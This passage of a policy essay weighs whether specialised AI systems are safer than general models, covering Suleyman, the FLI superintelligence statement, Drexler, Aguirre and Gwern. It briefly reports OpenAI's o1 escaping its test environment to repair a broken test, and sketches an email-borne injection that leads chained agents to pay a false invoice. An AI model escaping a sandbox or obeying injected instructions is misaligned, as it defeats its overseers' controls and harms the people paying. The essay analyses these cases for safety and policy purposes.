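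He also cites a study in which 95 percent of companies that had tried generative AI in pilot projects reported little or no return. The figure is evidence that many companies were disappointed in 2025, but not that specialised tools would have served them better.

The examples are better evidence, but they come from fields that suit specialised systems. Language models learn little from the web about protein shapes or how cars move in traffic. In finance and competitive programming, where much of the material is text, general models overtook specialised ones. Marcus's advice therefore seems sound for driving and much of biology, but more doubtful for a company that wants help with its contracts.

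### What Microsoft has promised

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a "humanist superintelligence" team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he promised systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He argued that such systems would be easier to contain and easier to align, meaning to make them care enough about people not to harm them. He was firmer in an article for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence" and that AI must remain subordinate to humanity forever.

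These commitments still allow Microsoft to build a wide range of systems. The first of the three uses in the announcement is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and cope with daily life, which is a very general product. Suleyman's definition on the company's AI website requires humanist superintelligence to be controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity, but doesn't restrict it to single fields. The announcement also sets no limit on autonomy that an outsider could check.

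Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. He wrote that it reached 85 percent accuracy on difficult cases, while doctors "max out at about 20%" and order more expensive tests. In the study, 20 percent was the doctors' average, not their maximum, and the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85 percent spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The newer results in *Science* showed a smaller lead.

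Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the announcement. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treats the new team as an attempt to catch up with rivals. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company has promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability. That promise will be more credible if Microsoft keeps it when doing so means giving up a product or a lead over a competitor.

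### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has much wider public support than the other proposals. Published on 22 October 2025, it calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

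On that description, the prohibition wouldn't cover a system that matched typical people at everything, or one that was superhuman only at chemistry. The Statement doesn't call for specialised systems, although the Future of Life Institute said in its press release that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. It also doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would measure consensus.

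The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. By late July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has since brought a similar but broader proposal to the US Congress.

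### Are specialised systems easier to test?

A tester who knows what a system is for can collect typical cases, add difficult ones and decide in advance what counts as a failure. If the system handles 3,000 typical cases without a serious error, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it makes serious errors in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. A general model with 1,000 uses would need three million cases for the same confidence about each use.

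Ease of testing is a real advantage of specialised systems, but it depends on the test cases resembling later use. KataGo, which only plays Go, had played an enormous number of games before anyone exploited its weakness with rings of stones. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses of this kind. Some narrow jobs, such as recommending drugs, are also hard to test because side effects can take years to appear.

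Drexler also expected services to make testing easier by checking one another's work. One could propose a design, a second could look for faults and a third could offer an alternative. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1 percent, but if they always miss the same faults, they will still miss 10 percent.

Such checks have probably become harder to arrange since 2019, because many services now run on the same few general models. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program and a separate program to check it should ask whether both contain the same model.

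### Limits on ability and autonomy

AlphaFold can't write a fraudulent email because it wasn't trained to write. A medical chatbot based on a general model probably has the ability, and only its instructions and filters stop it. Both products look specialised to the customer, but the chatbot's limits are much easier to remove than AlphaFold's, especially if the developer lets anyone download and modify the model.

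Drexler suggested several ways to build firmer limits. Developers could give a system only the information its task requires, train a smaller model to copy only the necessary skill, erase the system's memory after each job, or restrict its computing power and what it can communicate with. None of these measures requires understanding how the network works internally, but they can reduce performance. The translator in Drexler's own example benefits from knowing about chemistry and history, and would translate worse without that knowledge.

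Specialisation does even less to limit autonomy. A self-driving car performs only one task but makes thousands of decisions without human approval, while a general chatbot may do nothing until a user types a question. The car's narrowness does restrict how it can go wrong, since it may crash but won't take money from its owner's bank account. Anyone who also wants a person to approve important decisions has to require that separately, as Aguirre does.

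Keep the Future Human calls for guarantees about systems that act alone. Each guarantee should include a number, such as the chance of a failure per year, and a good reason to believe it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such reasons, for example by showing that a person can always shut a program down. Engineers can now prove simple properties of short programs. A proof that an off-switch works would cover only the program and the proof's assumptions, so it wouldn't help if an operator was afraid to press the switch.

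### How much of the value would remain?

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by doing without AGI. The world already has millions of scientists, and specialised tools could make them much more productive. AlphaFold and GraphCast support his view, because each is very useful to researchers or forecasters but can't do the rest of their jobs.

*Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that cures for some diseases would take longer if AGI were delayed, and says "This is a real cost." It argues that people can build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, but may not be able to reverse a catastrophe. Suppose waiting meant we would lose 1 percent of everything advanced AI could ever provide. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing all of it by five percentage points, but not by only half a point. People who agree about the benefits can therefore disagree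 about waiting because they disagree about the risk, or about how much safer a delay would make AGI.

Aguirre also expects almost everyone to enjoy the benefits eventually, but about 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived if a treatment had come sooner. However, nobody knows how many of those treatments require AGI.

The claim is less convincing for ordinary economic output. Coding speed has increased much more than the output of finished software, and a collection of tools that each improve one step could run into the same problem. Companies would also lose the chance to replace entire employees, which Aguirre thinks is the largest benefit for them. He considers much of that replacement harmful, so his estimate of what people would lose without general systems is lower than a company's would be.

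### The pull towards agents and general models

Holden Karnofsky suggested that even a very intelligent AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. In a response titled *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that people will settle for such tools.

Gwern objects on economic grounds that the person becomes a bottleneck. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed of trading. People may also stop adding anything. In chess competitions where a person and a program can play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting the other human's mistakes, including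 clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size, and the same principle applies to learning. He also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice.

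The proof assumes that the agent has already learned when not to act. It doesn't account for the resources that learning requires or the damage the agent might do in the meantime. It also supports making systems autonomous, but not making them general. AlphaZero generated its own practice games, and self-driving cars act without waiting for approval, but both are specialised. Gwern's objection is therefore much stronger against passive tools than against specialised agents.

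Companies favour general models mostly because they can spread the cost across many industries. A company can sell one general model to hospitals, banks and schools, but it has to recover the whole cost of a medical model from medicine. Buyers may also find one product easier to manage than twenty.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that developers may not have a free choice, because training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. One case doesn't establish the general claim, but it is a reason to test a supposedly passive system for unexpected initiative.

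Commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, however. Airlines and drug companies accept expensive safety rules that their competitors must also follow, and Gwern concedes that law and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Passive systems may also be at less of a disadvantage than he expects in some fields, since language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe approaches may advance faster and that companies and governments would have to coordinate. One company's voluntary promise is unlikely to survive much competition from such approaches. Aguirre's liability rules would apply to every developer in a country, but other countries would still need to adopt something similar.

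### Specialists made from general models

MAI-DxO and QwQ-Med-3 both depend on general models. If the best medical systems continue to do so, somebody has to build those general models first. Patients might see only a medical product, but the general model would still exist on a company's computers, where employees could use it for other purposes or thieves could steal it.

Most of MAI-DxO's diagnostic skill comes from the general model inside it, so a company that wants a better medical product will also want a better general model. This is a serious problem for Microsoft's position. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would also need a very general method behind its specialised systems.

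Drexler has a better answer because he never required a system's knowledge to be narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which updates his earlier model to cover large language models, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. On this view, a service can use a broad model if its task, memory and permissions are firmly limited. Aguirre can also accept a general model as a foundation if it is passive or no better than people.

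Some specialised systems, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, don't need a language model, and similar systems may be possible in other fields with large archives of measurements. But a policy that allowed only systems trained from scratch on data from one field would exclude the systems behind most of the recent progress in medicine, law and programming.

### When specialists work together

A large enough set of specialised systems might together act like the general system their designers wanted to avoid. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AIs working together as one route to superintelligence.

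Suppose a company has one program that reads email, another that makes plans and a third that pays bills. Neither the planner nor the payment program can do the other's job. But if the payment program carries out the planner's instructions, and the planner uses whatever the email program passes on without checking it, a stranger could get the company to pay a false invoice by sending an email. Each program could pass its own tests, because the fault lies in the connections. A company with 100 programs has 4,950 possible pairs to examine, and some faults may appear only when three or more programs interact.

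Drexler warned that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he called for research on how to prevent it. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later assurance that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Proponents can reply that connections between services are much easier to inspect than connections inside a neural network. An engineer can record every message, require a person to approve large payments and disconnect one service without stopping the rest. Keep the Future Human relies on this when it allows a combined system to be both general and highly capable, as long as it remains strictly under control. The reply is persuasive for the company with three programs, but weaker for thousands of services that exchange messages faster than anyone can read them, since people would then need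 other AI systems to monitor them.

### When one field is dangerous enough

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which broadly covers models that could find and exploit serious weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

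Astra is a general model, so the rating doesn't show how easily somebody could build a specialised system with the same cyber skills. But a program with only those skills could cause much of the same damage, because an attacker who wanted to break into a power company wouldn't need a system with unrelated abilities. Cyber skills are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts, because defenders need to find the same weaknesses that attackers do. The persuasion experiments suggest that a system could also be dangerously good at changing people's minds without being very general.

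Aguirre makes an exception to his tiers for this reason. He thinks an expert system for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Drexler also expected AI services to help people who wanted to do harm, though he thought other services could help detect and defend against them.

Specialised systems can leave out dangerous abilities that their users don't need. A program that helps with tax returns, for example, needn't have advanced hacking skills. Governments could then control access to the few specialised systems that are dangerous, much as they control access to explosives or dangerous viruses. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra have a similar purpose, but the hacking ability remains in a model that many people use, and the restrictions depend on safeguards to block it.

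### What a rule would have to measure

A law could define a specialised system by its stated purpose, but a company could then sell a general model as a medical one. Regulators would need evidence about what the system can do, and they would also have to decide how wide a field may be, which is hard. Aguirre, for example, counts DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play board games and video games, as strong in generality, but not AlphaFold, while someone else could reasonably call both narrow.

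Testing a system on tasks outside its field would identify many general models, but not all. A medical chatbot may be able to write computer code but refuse because of its instructions, so a tester who fails to get code from it hasn't shown that it lacks the ability.

A better test might measure how easily a system can learn something new. Regulators could take a supposedly medical system, train it briefly on law, programming and other unrelated subjects, and compare it with a small model that had the same training. AlphaFold would probably fail in all of these subjects, while a language model that doctors use would probably improve quickly. The result would depend on how much extra training the regulators allowed, and the test would be expensive.

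Autonomy is difficult to measure because it depends on the software connected to a model as well as on the model itself. A chatbot only produces text, but a short program can turn it into an agent, without changing the model, by carrying out its suggestions and feeding back the results so that it can choose the next step. A rule limiting autonomy would therefore have to cover the businesses that connect models to email, bank accounts and machinery, as well as the companies that train them. It could specify which actions need approval and how long a system may work without any.

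Computing power is the easiest to count, because few companies can make the advanced chips that large models need. Aguirre would count all the computing power behind a system's answers, including any used to build other AIs that generated its training data. QwQ-Med-3's training was short, but its total under his rule would also include the training of the Gemini models that generated its training data. The rule would make it harder to disguise a general model as a small specialised one, although regulators would need records that a foreign developer might refuse to provide.

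Computing power is not a direct measure of a system's breadth or danger. A huge weather model could exceed a cap on computing power, while a much smaller model could be good enough at hacking to cause serious harm. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap. If they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could stay under a cap of 10^27 calculations while building a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. Aguirre expects regulators to lower the cap as algorithms improve, but each reduction would affect more companies and more ordinary hardware.

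Regulators could choose which systems to examine based on their computing power, then test them for breadth and dangerous skills. They would still need separate checks for small systems in fields such as virology and hacking. Because tests can't prove that an ability is absent, the outcome of many borderline cases would depend on who has to provide the evidence. Aguirre would require developers to show that their systems are narrow, weak or passive. If regulators had to prove the opposite, a company could keep a general model on the market for as long as its abilities remained in doubt.
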